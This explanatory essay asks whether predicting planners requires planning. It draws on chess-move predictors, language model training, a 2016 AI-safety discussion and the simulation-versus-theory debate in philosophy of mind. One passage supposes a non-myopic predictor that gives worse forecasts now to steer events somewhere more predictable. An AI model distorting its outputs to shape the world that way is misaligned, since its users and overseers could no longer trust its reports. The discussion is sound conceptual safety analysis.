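# Whether Predicting Agents Accurately Requires Agent-Like Computation

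## Predictors, agents and planning

People, animals, firms and some computer programs act on plans, and a forecast of what they will do next has to account for those plans somehow. A system that predicts planners accurately might have to do some planning itself, which might make it a kind of agent. The question matters in practice because the basic training of large language models consists of predicting text, much of it written by people pursuing goals.

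Suppose a system has to predict the next move of a strong chess player, who has the white pieces. Black's king is in the corner on h8, with its own pawns on g7 and h7 and a black rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen that can reach g8. White moves the queen to g8, next to the king, where the rook can take it. A search one move deep would count this as losing the most powerful piece on the board, while a search two moves deep would find that it wins. The knight guards the queen, so the king cannot capture it and the rook must. The rook then blocks the king's only exit, and the knight moves to f7 with checkmate.

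A forecaster who follows that sequence will put a high probability on the queen move, while one who only tallies the pieces will put it near zero. A correct forecast could come from working out the player's plan, but it could also come from recognizing a familiar pattern. Chess players call this finish the smothered mate, and it has appeared in so many games that a system could learn what the position looks like and which move goes with it, without working out anything. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a pattern-based predictor that relies on how often short runs of moves follow one another at each skill level.

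### The basic terms

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to the next observation, and it is judged by how accurate those probabilities are. For example, the chess program Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026), takes a board position and both players' ratings and gives a probability for each possible next move. An agent, provisionally, is a system that selects actions for their expected effect on a goal. There are stricter and looser definitions, but the chess engine Stockfish fits this one because it picks the move it rates best for winning.

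A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as a table showing how often a certain grandmaster plays each move in each position. The definition doesn't specify where the probabilities come from, which might be habit or an hour's calculation. Under this definition, a player's policy and a perfect predictor of that player are the same mathematical object, a function from positions to probabilities over moves. They differ in how the function came about and how its output is used, and this causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

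The remaining terms describe what happens inside a system. A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and causes the system to fit its behaviour to that outcome. For example, a thermostat's setting stands for a target temperature, and lowering it from 20 to 18 degrees changes when the boiler fires. A state that merely correlates with the outcome the behaviour leads to does not qualify. Planning means choosing present steps by working out what they lead to and how well that serves a goal, as when a chess player gives up the queen because the forced reply allows checkmate.

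Search is a form of planning that generates several candidate courses of action and compares them. Stockfish searches when it follows the queen move, a rook move and many others through their continuations and picks the best. Look-ahead is a broader term for representing later steps and using them to choose the present one, with or without comparing alternatives. A player who starts with the queen because they picture the knight landing on f7 has looked ahead, even if they considered no other first move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) makes the same distinction, reporting look-ahead along a single line of play and leaving open whether the network compares several.

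### Scoring a prediction

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event comes, so predictors need a score that takes the probability itself into account. The usual one is log loss. Take the probability p that the predictor gave to what actually happened, take its natural logarithm, and flip the sign:

loss = −ln(p)

A lower loss is better. Suppose a predictor gives the queen move 60%, a rook move 30% and all other moves combined 10%. The loss is 0.51 if White plays the queen move and 1.20 if White plays the rook move. It would be 4.61 for a move the predictor had given 1%, and infinite for a move it had given 0%.

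Log loss favours honest probabilities. Suppose players of a certain strength find a queen sacrifice six times in ten. A predictor that gives it a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or 0.673. One that gives it 90% does better when the sacrifice appears but much worse when it doesn't, for an average of 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303, or 0.984. Any probability other than 60% gives a higher average loss. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which Gneiting and Raftery define in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) as one where a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. The remaining loss of 0.673 reflects variation among the players, and a predictor could reduce it only with more information about them.

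The score also doesn't depend on whether a move is good. If players of this strength usually miss the mate, a predictor scores better by giving it a low probability, and an engine that always predicted the winning move would score badly.

Chess researchers often report a simpler measure, move-matching accuracy, which is the share of positions in which the predictor's top-ranked move is the one the player made. It is easier to read but discards the predicted probabilities, so the 60% and 90% forecasters above have identical accuracy.

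### How a language model predicts, and what further training changes

A language model is a predictor of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each place in the text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. The training loss, which Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) write out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, is the log loss summed over the tokens of the text:

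loss = −Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers this sum, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The training text is fixed beforehand, so the probabilities the model gives at one position don't affect the tokens that follow.

To generate text from a model's predictions, a program repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The resulting text may depict a character with aims of its own. The essay *Simulators* distinguishes such characters from the network that computes the probabilities.

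The draw need not follow those probabilities exactly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the model's raw score z for each token is divided by a number τ, the temperature, before conversion into a probability:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ exp(z_u / τ)

At temperature τ = 1, tokens are sampled with the probabilities the model predicted. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as τ approaches zero, sampling always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Because text sampled at low temperature distorts the model's predictions, the predicted probabilities are better evidence of its accuracy.

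A base model has had only this predictive training. Most chatbots people use have had more. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers published every stage. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the base model had general pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on smaller amounts of selected and long documents. Two models built from it then had supervised training on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

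Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards instead of log loss. The model generates a whole answer, a grader gives it a reward, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that, in reinforcement learning terms, the model is now a policy and the tokens are its actions. The network still outputs a probability for each token, but that probability no longer means the same thing. Suppose 60% of the documents containing a certain sum give the right answer and 40% give a wrong one. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are also 60% and 40%. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the expected reward equals the probability of the right answer, so it is highest when that probability is 100%.

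In practice the pull is usually weaker, because many training methods penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. For this reason, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the process as redistributing probability within the distribution that pretraining produced.

Base models are a cleaner test of claims about prediction, mainly because they were trained only to predict. If a researcher finds planning in a model that has also had reinforcement learning, the rewards may have produced it, since planning helps to earn them. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model as each wrote short programs. They found some planning in both, though the base version carried it out less well. They interpret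 this as tuning having refined something already present.

The second reason concerns the models' outputs. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Base models were mostly calibrated when they answered directly, while models with further training were often overconfident. In one model family that the researchers tracked through successive stages of training, calibration worsened mainly with preference tuning. Supervised training, which still uses log loss, worsened it much less.

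Reinforcement learning alone need not narrow a model's outputs much. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the answers to a single prompt varied in meaning across the Olmo 3 family. The two model lines that went through all three post-training stages kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety, and most of the loss came before reinforcement learning began. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

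Base models sometimes predict human decisions more accurately than further-trained ones. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of base and further-trained models to predict about 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion and other games lasting several rounds. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the further-trained one in 22. The further-trained models did better on one-shot games, by roughly four to one, and on simple lotteries, by roughly two to one.

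The boundary between base models and models given further training is also getting less clear, so whether a given "base" model is a clean test depends on the details of its training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later stages of Olmo 3's base training, so a model that has only ever predicted text may have predicted a good deal of explicit planning. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) goes further by applying reinforcement learning to next-token prediction itself, with the model generating a chain of reasoning before it predicts a token.

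### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about predictors and planning tend to slide between three claims:

1. Planning helps prediction.
2. Planning is necessary for accurate prediction under realistic limits.
3. A predictor that contains planning is itself an agent.

The second claim needs the words "under realistic limits". Without limits it is false, because a table listing a player's habits in every possible position would predict that player with no planning at all. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build such a table. Any real predictor has limited memory, time and data, and the claim is that it must plan to predict the player within those limits. Such limits can also cause errors when nobody is planning. The forum post *more on predicting agents* describes a hypothetical agent that acts on a polynomial of some degree, and a predictor that can represent polynomials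 only up to some other degree. If the predictor's maximum is too low, it will usually make mistakes, and a higher maximum would fix the problem without any planning.

Adding a search procedure can improve a predictor even when search isn't needed to reach that level of accuracy. Monroe and colleagues report that Allie, an earlier predictor of human chess moves, matched 55.7% of moves by itself and 55.9% with search added. Maia-3 then reached 57.1% with no search procedure and fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters. These results concern search as a separate procedure, and they leave open what kind of computation Maia-3's network performs internally.

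Matilda, a predictor aimed at very strong chess players, shows how the second claim could hold without the third. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, has Stockfish search and evaluate each one, and uses a small network to adjust the probabilities based on the results. For blitz players rated above 3000, this cut log loss by 18.5%. If no practical system could predict those players as well without searching, then planning would be necessary to predict them that accurately. Matilda would still output probabilities for a human's move, and its training would still penalise it for giving high probability to a brilliant move that humans overlook. It does not select those probabilities for their effect on the game, so by the provisional definition it contains planning but is not an agent. If the Stockfish component is an agent in its own right, then Matilda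 contains an agent, but that does not make the whole predictor one.

A predictor that maximised its accuracy over the long run would meet the definition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists such an agent among the things a language model might turn out to be. It could give a slightly worse forecast now if that forecast would steer events somewhere more predictable. The paper describes a pure predictor as myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and does not distort early outputs to make later ones easier to get right. A myopic predictor would not sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later, however much planning went into each forecast.

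## The argument that predicting a planner requires planning

The claim that a predictor must plan in order to be accurate under realistic limits rests mainly on an argument by elimination. There are only so many ways to get a planner's behaviour right, and all but one of them look unaffordable:

1. A planner's behaviour depends on the result of its planning.
2. Simulating the planner physically, cell by cell or atom by atom, costs too much.
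3. Storing the right answer for every possible situation is impossible.
4. The only remaining method is to infer the planner's goal and plan towards it.
5. So a predictor that is both accurate and affordable must plan.

Suppose a delivery driver leaves a depot every morning for a shop across the river, and normally turns left out of the gate. One day the bridge on that route is shut and she turns right, although the bridge is five miles away and nothing near the gate has changed. Her first turn depends on the road miles ahead because she has worked out where each turn leads. A predictor that knows the bridge is shut must somehow infer that she will turn right.

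The predictor could simulate the driver's brain and see which way the simulated driver goes. That would take an enormous amount of computation, and the predictor would still contain planning, because the simulated driver would be planning her detour inside it. The premise about the amount of computation supports the narrower point that the predictor has planning abilities of its own and isn't just running a copy of hers.

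A predictor could also look up the driver's first turn, if someone had listed it for every combination of closed roads, weather and deliveries. Otherwise, it could infer that she is trying to reach the shop, find a route there that avoids the bridge, and predict its first turn. The argument leads to this last method, which must account for her limitations as well as her goal, since a driver who doesn't know the back streets won't take the fastest detour.

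### The exchange of 2016

Much of this argument appeared in a 2016 online discussion. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published notes on a conversation with its executive director, Nate Soares, about two kinds of AI system. Goal-directed systems pursue some outcome in the world, while act-based systems work from short-term predictions, such as what a human would do or approve of. Taylor saw an advantage in act-based systems because people can check their predictions against what happens. Soares answered that any system able to predict people must already contain "consequentialist" machinery, meaning reasoning that picks steps for their consequences. He added that its builders would probably have to understand such reasoning first.

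Daniel Dewey, who also worked on AI risk, objected to that last point in the comments. He wrote that people will presumably build predictors that handle many kinds of system without understanding each kind in advance, and asked why planners should be different. The page *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies* includes his objection and the answers he received.

Taylor replied with a paraphrase of Soares's reasoning. She began with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. In principle, this method could learn a physical model of a person and run it, but no real machine could do that much computation. A practical predictor might instead infer the person's goal and use its own planning ability to find the plan. Trusting its predictions would then require knowing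 how that ability works. Taylor added that she wasn't sure what to think of the argument. Her version leaves out a premise about stored answers, which the full argument needs because a large enough table of answers could also predict the person without planning.

Dewey was not convinced. He expected that a learned model of his thinking, far cruder than a model of his whole brain, could roughly predict most of what he does. He wrote that a machine would not need "hand-made planning faculties" to learn to predict planners, just as it would not need weather faculties to predict the weather. He also noted that humans plan with neural networks, which suggests a network can learn to plan.

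Soares had given Taylor reasons to think planning is harder to learn than vision, another skill that networks learn without much help from theory. Recognizing an object doesn't take a long chain of thought, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it, and the human brain uses something similar. He also thought planning towards the wrong goal is much more dangerous than misidentifying an object, though that bears on safety and not on whether prediction requires planning.

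The disagreement was smaller than it first seemed. Dewey denied that anyone has to build planning into a predictor, which leaves open whether a trained predictor ends up with it. Taylor came to agree that nobody has to build it in. Her example was the neural Turing machine, a network that can read from and write to a separate memory. If planning improves its predictions, training can produce planning without anyone needing to understand how the result works. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave Dewey a similar answer. He wrote that if the builders leave planning out, there is "still probably consequentialism somewhere inside your model", and they won't understand it because a brute-force search produced it. Christiano thought the argument was mostly right, but he rejected the conclusions that Soares's colleagues drew from it about what safety researchers should work on.

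So they all accepted that a predictor could learn to plan without being designed to, but they disagreed about whether people must understand planning to make such a predictor safe. Taylor worried about a system that is very good at planning but mediocre at working out the goal. In the driver's case, it might find a very good detour to the wrong shop. A predictor that relied on habit would make a simpler mistake and send her to the closed bridge. Taylor thought a very accurate predictor would be safe and that the danger came from predictors that were only fairly accurate.

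No one in the exchange had experimental evidence. The exchange is useful mainly because it separates what a predictor contains from what its builders must know. The rest of the argument concerns only what the predictor contains.

### Choosing what to compute

When Dewey resisted the first argument, Taylor offered another, which doesn't depend on the predictor inferring anyone's goal. People choose what to think about. To answer a hard mathematics question, they identify roughly what kind of question it is, pick a way of breaking it up, work on one piece, and use the result to decide what to do next. A system predicting their answer has much the same problem. If it breaks the question into unhelpful pieces, it will waste computing time and need an enormous amount of hardware to predict well. Taylor concluded that a system that predicts a person well must be at least as good at choosing computations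 as the person is at choosing thoughts.

A predictor need not follow the same steps as the agent it predicts. Suppose a pupil takes ten minutes to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. A predictor can multiply 50 by 101 and predict the pupil's answer, 5,050, almost at once. This works only if the pupil adds correctly. To predict a wrong answer, the predictor would need to know something about where the pupil tends to make mistakes, which depends on the steps the pupil takes.

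Dewey pointed out that this claim was broader than the one they had begun with. They had been discussing whether a predictor needs to plan in order to emulate a planner. Taylor was now arguing that a predictor of anything difficult has to set priorities, which would be just as true of predicting the weather.

A predictor with limited computing power has to choose what to compute in detail whenever its subject is too complicated to compute in full, even if the subject has no goals. For example, a weather model divides the atmosphere into cells. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the work by about eight, because it gives four times as many columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long. Forecasters don't have enough computing power to use narrow cells everywhere, so they do best to put them where they improve the forecast most, perhaps around a developing storm.

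Taylor agreed that good weather forecasting probably requires some choice of what to compute, but she thought fairly primitive planning would be enough. A neural network could pick which simulations to run, and training could reward it according to how much each one improved the forecast. She did not expect anything so simple to predict a person doing original research for more than an hour.

Setting priorities doesn't always involve planning. A fixed rule to use narrow cells wherever air pressure changes fastest sets priorities without working out what any choice leads to. A program that estimates how much each possible simulation would improve the forecast, and then runs the best one, is searching. Training might give Taylor's network either a rule of thumb or a method of estimating benefits. A network that carries out the same operations on every input doesn't choose among computations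 while it runs.

This argument applies more strongly to predictors whose computation varies more from case to case. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a language model generates reasoning before it predicts a token. This is close to what Taylor described, since the model's own output determines what it computes next. But this kind of planning is about which computations the predictor runs. A weather forecaster could be very good at it and still be unable to plan a journey, so it doesn't follow that a predictor of drivers plans routes. Whether choosing computations gives a predictor a goal of its own is a separate question, about agency.

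### Stored answers

A table of answers is the clearest case of prediction without planning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used one to argue that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it. John McCarthy had mentioned such a table in passing in 1956, and Block worked the idea out in detail.

Imagine that programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side talks sensibly throughout, and store the list in a machine. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but all it does is compare strings of text. Block concluded that being disposed to behave in a certain way is never enough to make a system intelligent.

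Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the problem is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The argument about prediction doesn't depend on who is right, because a machine that only looks up strings isn't planning in either case.

Block's machine would become a predictor if its table stored, for every possible text, the right probability for each possible next token instead of a reply. It would have the lowest achievable log loss on anything a planner wrote, without working out any consequences. So, like the table of a chess player's habits, it shows that accurate prediction doesn't logically require planning.

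But someone would have to fill in the table, either by observing the planner in every situation or by working out what it would do in each. The planning might therefore still happen, only earlier.

The table would also be far too big. Take texts of 40 tokens, which is about 30 English words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000 possibilities at each of the 40 places, so the number of texts is

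50,000^40 = 5^40 × 10^160 ≈ 9 × 10^187

or about 10^188. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a practical table would omit them. If only ten tokens are plausible at each place, 10^40 texts remain. A machine writing a trillion entries a second would need about 3 × 10^20 years to store them, more than twenty billion times the age of the universe. With only three plausible tokens at each place, there are about 1.2 × 10^19 texts, and the same machine would finish in under five months. But for texts of 400 tokens, about a page of a paperback, three choices at each place give about 10^191 texts, far too many to store.

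So the premise about storage is true of long, varied behaviour but can be false when behaviour is short and repetitive. Even where it is true, it rules out only complete tables, and a predictor can use more compact methods.

A table built from records also has no entries for situations nobody has recorded, so a predictor needs a rule to cover them. This is the best reason to expect planning in a trained predictor. If the driver's choices across a huge number of possible road closures all follow from her wanting to reach the shop, a map, a goal and a method for finding routes can replace an enormous table. Training a predictor to fit many cases with limited memory may well produce something like this, but it may also produce another rule that is nearly as compact and faster to run.

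### Other ways to predict a planner

The argument is valid only if physical simulation, complete storage and planning towards an inferred goal are the only options, but Dewey had already described a fourth. This is an approximate model of a person's thinking, much coarser than a physical simulation and much smaller than a full table. A model of the driver might consist of a few facts: she follows her satnav, dislikes motorways, and turns right when the bridge is shut. Such a model could include some planning, but it doesn't have to. Models built from habits and scripts can predict a good deal of everyday behaviour.

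A predictor might also do only part of the planning. It could follow each route for two junctions and then use a learned estimate of how promising each position is, or it could plan only on mornings when something unusual has happened. This is still planning, so it doesn't refute the conclusion, but it weakens it considerably, because the predictor does much less planning than one that works out the driver's whole route every day.

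A predictor could also use amortised prediction, in which a trained shortcut replaces computation it would otherwise repeat for each case. For example, engineers could solve a million routing problems with a route-finding program, then train a network on the solutions to predict the first turn directly from the map. The program did the planning when it produced the training examples. The network might have learned a compressed version of the same procedure, or it might have learned cues that usually give the same answer. Either could make it accurate on familiar maps, so the engineers would have to test it on unfamiliar ones or look inside it to find out which it had learned.

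Finally, planners often reveal their plans. If the driver has written her route on a clipboard, anyone who can read it can predict her turns. Many texts also include a plan. A proof may begin by describing its strategy, and a report may open with a list of its sections. A language model can then predict much of what follows by keeping track of that plan. A predictor would have most reason to plan when predicting the passage where the writer first settles on the plan, because there is no written plan to follow yet.

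Given these options, the argument no longer proves its conclusion. It becomes the weaker claim that, at some level of difficulty, planning is the most efficient way to reach the required accuracy. Christiano made a claim of this kind when he wrote that it isn't clear which prediction problems need consequentialist reasoning and which ones a direct search for predictors can solve. He treated the behaviour of intelligent agents as the standard example of something hard to predict without such reasoning.

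### The accuracy, range and budget the conclusion needs

The conclusion is more defensible with several conditions attached. A predictor will probably do some planning if it has to be nearly as accurate as possible about a planner's considered choices, in situations too varied for records or simple rules to cover, and with far too little computing power to simulate the planner.

The condition about accuracy matters because planning may affect only a small share of cases. Suppose the driver takes her usual route on the 95% of mornings when the bridge is open. On the other 5% she takes one of nine detours, each equally often, depending on which other roads are shut. A predictor that always names the usual route is right 95% of the time. A better predictor checks the bridge but can't work out the detour, so when the bridge is shut it gives each detour a probability of 1/9. Its log loss is ln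 9, or 2.20, on those mornings and close to zero on the others, for an average of 0.11. A predictor that also works out the detour has an average log loss close to zero.

The whole improvement comes from the one morning in twenty when the bridge is shut. A predictor can have an excellent average score without planning, so its accuracy on those mornings is a better test, especially when it hasn't seen the combination of closures before.

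If the same few bridge closures recur, a short list of detours works as well as planning. But a city with 40 bridges, each either open or shut, has 2^40 possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and no record of past mornings will cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Even then, a rule such as "take the nearest open bridge" might be right most of the time. Planning becomes necessary only if every such rule that is practical to compute fails too often for the accuracy required.

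The argument applies only if the predictor has enough computation to plan but not enough for exhaustive methods. With unlimited computation, it could use a complete table or a physical simulation instead. With very little, it couldn't plan even if planning would help, and it would have to settle for lower accuracy. It also matters whether the computation happens during training or prediction, because a trained shortcut can take a lot of computation to learn and very little to use. How often such shortcuts exist is partly a question for complexity theory.

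The participants in the 2016 exchange judged how hard a case was mainly by how long the person being predicted has to think. Christiano passed on a suggestion that researchers can directly train a network to do anything a human can do in a tenth of a second. Taylor thought her argument about choosing computations was clear for a person who thinks for two weeks but less clear for one who thinks for a minute, since pattern recognition might be enough in some of the shorter cases. These figures were guesses made before large language models existed. Thinking time is also an imperfect measure, because a pupil can spend ten minutes adding up numbers that a predictor can total with one multiplication.

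## Predicting people by running one's own decision-making

People are planners who routinely predict other planners, so how they do it bears on whether prediction requires planning. Philosophers have two main answers. Simulation theorists hold that people predict someone's decision by making it themselves in imagination, using the same mental processes they use for their own decisions. If so, people often predict others' plans by doing the planning themselves. Theory-theorists hold that people apply stored knowledge of how minds work, much as an engineer applies knowledge of how bridges work.

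The modern dispute dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately challenged theory-theory, then the standard view. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. In *Replication and Functionalism*, first published in 1986, Heal (2003) argued against the idea that people view one another as they view stars or clouds, as complicated objects whose insides they have to guess from outside.

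### Deciding on someone else's behalf

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates simulation theory with a man called Frank, who is standing outside Central Café. He wants a beer and believes the café sells it. On the simulation account, someone predicting Frank goes through these steps:

1. She works out what he wants and believes.
2. She feeds these into her own decision-making system as pretend inputs, although she doesn't want a beer and is nowhere near the café.
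3. Her system handles them as it would handle real beliefs and desires, and produces the decision to go in.
4. That decision doesn't reach the parts of her mind that control movement, so she stays where she is.
5. She attributes the decision to Frank and expects him to go in.

Gordon called this running the system "off-line". Most of its inputs are the predictor's own. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes at length Gordon's example of a man who asks himself what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. The man pretends only that there are footsteps, and he really does believe that such a sound would probably mean an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. To predict someone else, he would make further changes only where that person differs from him. This saves a great deal of work because he doesn't have to list everything the other person believes.

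Goldman gave two conditions for an accurate simulation. The predictor must start in states relevantly similar to the other person's, and the same kind of process must drive both minds. If both hold, the two people will reach matching decisions, even if the predictor doesn't know how the process works. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare simulation to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel instead of calculating its behaviour from a textbook. They are theory-theorists, but they set out the simulation account in more detail than its defenders had.

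The account must also explain how people find the beliefs and desires to use as inputs. Gordon and Goldman suggested that people try different sets until one produces the behaviour they have seen, and prefer the set that requires the least pretending. Bayesian models of goal inference formalize this trial and error as a probability calculation.

How much planning a simulation involves depends on the decision. Simulating Frank's decision requires hardly any planning. But Gordon also mentioned chess players who picture the board from the opponent's side and decide what to play. A player who predicts the smothered mate this way does the same look-ahead as the opponent.

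### Heal's argument

Gordon and Goldman mainly made claims about mental mechanisms, which experiments could refute. Heal proposed a more basic reason why predicting someone's reasoning requires reasoning. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994), she argues that the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern.

Suppose someone believes several things about the stock market and is wondering whether bond prices will rise. A predictor may know from general psychology that people tend to believe what follows from their other beliefs, but can't learn from it what follows from these particular beliefs, because that depends on how stocks and bonds are related. Heal concluded that the predictor has to think the same thoughts and work through their implications.

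She added that a theory of thinking detailed enough to replace this work would be extraordinary. It would have to specify which of countless background facts matter to each inference, a difficulty that artificial intelligence researchers call the frame problem. Theory-theorists would have to suppose that everyone learned the solution as a small child and knows it without realising it.

Stich and Nichols accept part of this. In *Rethinking Co-cognition* (Nichols and Stich 1998), they recall an example of their own in which Stich wants to predict what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789. The obvious method is to do the sum, which comes to 1,368. They also point out that the shared beliefs needn't be true, since two followers of the same mistaken religion can predict each other's conclusions.

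Heal disagreed with Nichols and Stich over whether a predictor always has to think about the same subject as the other person. Heal called this "co-cognition" and held that in usual and central cases it is required as a matter of principle. Nichols and Stich replied with the example of Jack, who knows nothing about a New Age religion whose followers say things like "karma" has been "prigilated". Jack can't predict what a believer will conclude from a few such sentences, but if someone tells him enough of her other beliefs, he can deduce the conclusion without understanding the words.

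Heal replied that Jack still shares the believer's logic, since he understands words like "unless". So Nichols and Stich invented a sect whose logical words Jack doesn't know either. He learns only that members who have believed a sentence of the form "p * q" for more than three days also come to believe "%q". He can then predict a new belief by copying symbols.

This example refutes the claim that prediction always requires understanding the subject, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that prediction requires the same computation. Someone had to give Jack the rule, and a single rule covers few cases. Suppose he had to predict the totals a careful accountant will reach, and was given rules for manipulating digits that worked for every sum. By following them he would be adding, even if he didn't know that the symbols stood for numbers. A forecaster who relies on patterns avoids reproducing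 the other person's reasoning only if the patterns are simpler than that reasoning.

### Unfamiliar minds and predictable mistakes

Simulation works best between similar minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that if he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines will depend on his knowledge of physics. He asked why imagining being another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person, unlike a bridge, has a mind like the predictor's, so predictors can use their own minds directly. The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that the predictor must then assume the minds are alike, which is already a piece of theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simulation theorist can reply that the minds only have to be alike, and the predictor doesn't need to have any belief about the likeness.

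This defence also limits the theory. The less someone's mind resembles the predictor's, the more the predictor has to rely on other knowledge. Heal accepts such a limit even between people. She thinks simulation can predict that someone who wants sushi, and believes a restaurant delivers it, will phone the restaurant, but not how a drug will affect someone's mood, because the drug doesn't give them a reason for anything.

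Irrational choices are a harder test. Stich and Nichols describe an experiment with an office lottery in which tickets cost $1. The seller handed some buyers a ticket and let others choose one. On the morning of the draw, the seller tried to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had been handed a ticket asked for an average of $1.96, while those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67. Stich asked large classes of students what they would do in each case, and almost none predicted the difference.

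If the students had accurately run their own decision-making offline, it should have shown the same quirk, whether or not they knew about the quirk. Someone who had only read the two averages would have predicted better without simulating anyone.

Simulation theorists can answer the lottery result in two ways. The first is that imagining one has chosen a ticket may not produce the attachment that really choosing one does, so the simulation would fail Goldman's condition about starting states. The second, from Heal, is that simulation covers only rational steps of thought. Nichols and Stich object that no ordinary standard of rationality separates the choices people predict well from the ones they predict badly. They had argued in 1992 that ignorance of psychology should never spoil a simulation, but they later agreed with Heal that this test is too crude, because knowledge can affect simulation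 too. The lottery result still shows that people don't reliably simulate choices of this kind.

Some predictions also happen too fast for much deliberation. In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, Clarke cites a finding that experienced tennis players react to where a serve is heading within 127 milliseconds of the start of the movement, about as long as it takes to recognise a speech sound. Clarke suggests that people perceive some goals directly instead of reasoning about them, though he allows that the players may be responding to details of the movement and not to a goal. Either way, they predict a purposeful action without working out the server's plan.

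### Tacit knowledge instead of simulation

Theory-theorists say that people predict others using tacit knowledge, which is information that people use but can't state. It might include the principle that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. Anyone who tacitly knows this can predict, without pretending to want beer themselves, that Frank will enter the café.

Goldman objected that philosophers have had great trouble stating the principles of this supposed theory, and that small children could hardly have learned them. Stich and Nichols reply that the same is true of grammar. Linguists have no complete grammar of any language, yet children quickly learn to tell which sentences are grammatical, and they can't be doing it by simulating anyone. Stich and Nichols also count any stored body of information about a subject as a "theory", including one spread across the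 connections of a neural network. On that broad definition, a tacit theory could in principle give the same predictions as a simulation in every case.

Gordon thought simulation was the simpler explanation, because people already have a decision-making system and don't need a second store of knowledge about how decisions work. Stich and Nichols replied that simulation needs extra machinery to supply pretend inputs and disconnect the output, while theory-theory can use the machinery people already use to apply their knowledge of physical objects. They said neither side gains much from arguments about simplicity without working models of both.

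Gordon's argument also depends on the predictor already being able to plan. People can predict others by reusing a decision-making system they have for other reasons. A system that has only ever predicted would have to acquire planning specifically to improve its predictions. So even if people do predict one another by simulation, the method might be harder for a predictor that doesn't already plan.

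### A theory that does the planning

The principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want is not enough to predict a chess move. It implies that White will play the move White thinks best, but not which move that is. To identify the move, a tacit theory could include a procedure for working out what each move leads to, but applying such a theory would be planning.

Stich and Nichols report a similar point from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who believed people make their own decisions by applying a tacit theory of decision. If so, someone who runs their decision-making offline is both simulating and using a theory.

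Davies shows why the two views are hard to distinguish. On his account, a person tacitly knows a theory if their inner workings match its structure, with a separate causal component corresponding to each principle. An offline decision-making system could meet that condition.

Heal illustrates the problem with someone who carries a spare heart and experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will respond to climbing three flights of stairs. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle each affect the predictions, just as separate statements in a theory of the heart would. By this definition, the owner therefore has a tacit theory of hearts, and someone with a spare mind would have a tacit theory of minds.

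Stich and Nichols try to distinguish simulation theory from theory-theory by where the knowledge used for prediction is located. If it is in the system that makes the predictor's own decisions, simulation theory is correct, and if it is anywhere else, theory-theory is correct. Davies notes that theory-theorists might then have to claim that people have two copies of the same theory, one for deciding and one for predicting. He prefers to distinguish imagining that it is raining from imagining "I believe that it is raining". Someone who only imagines the rain is processing thoughts about weather, so the process doesn't embody a theory of minds. Heal answers that the predictor still begins and ends with a thought about what another person believes.

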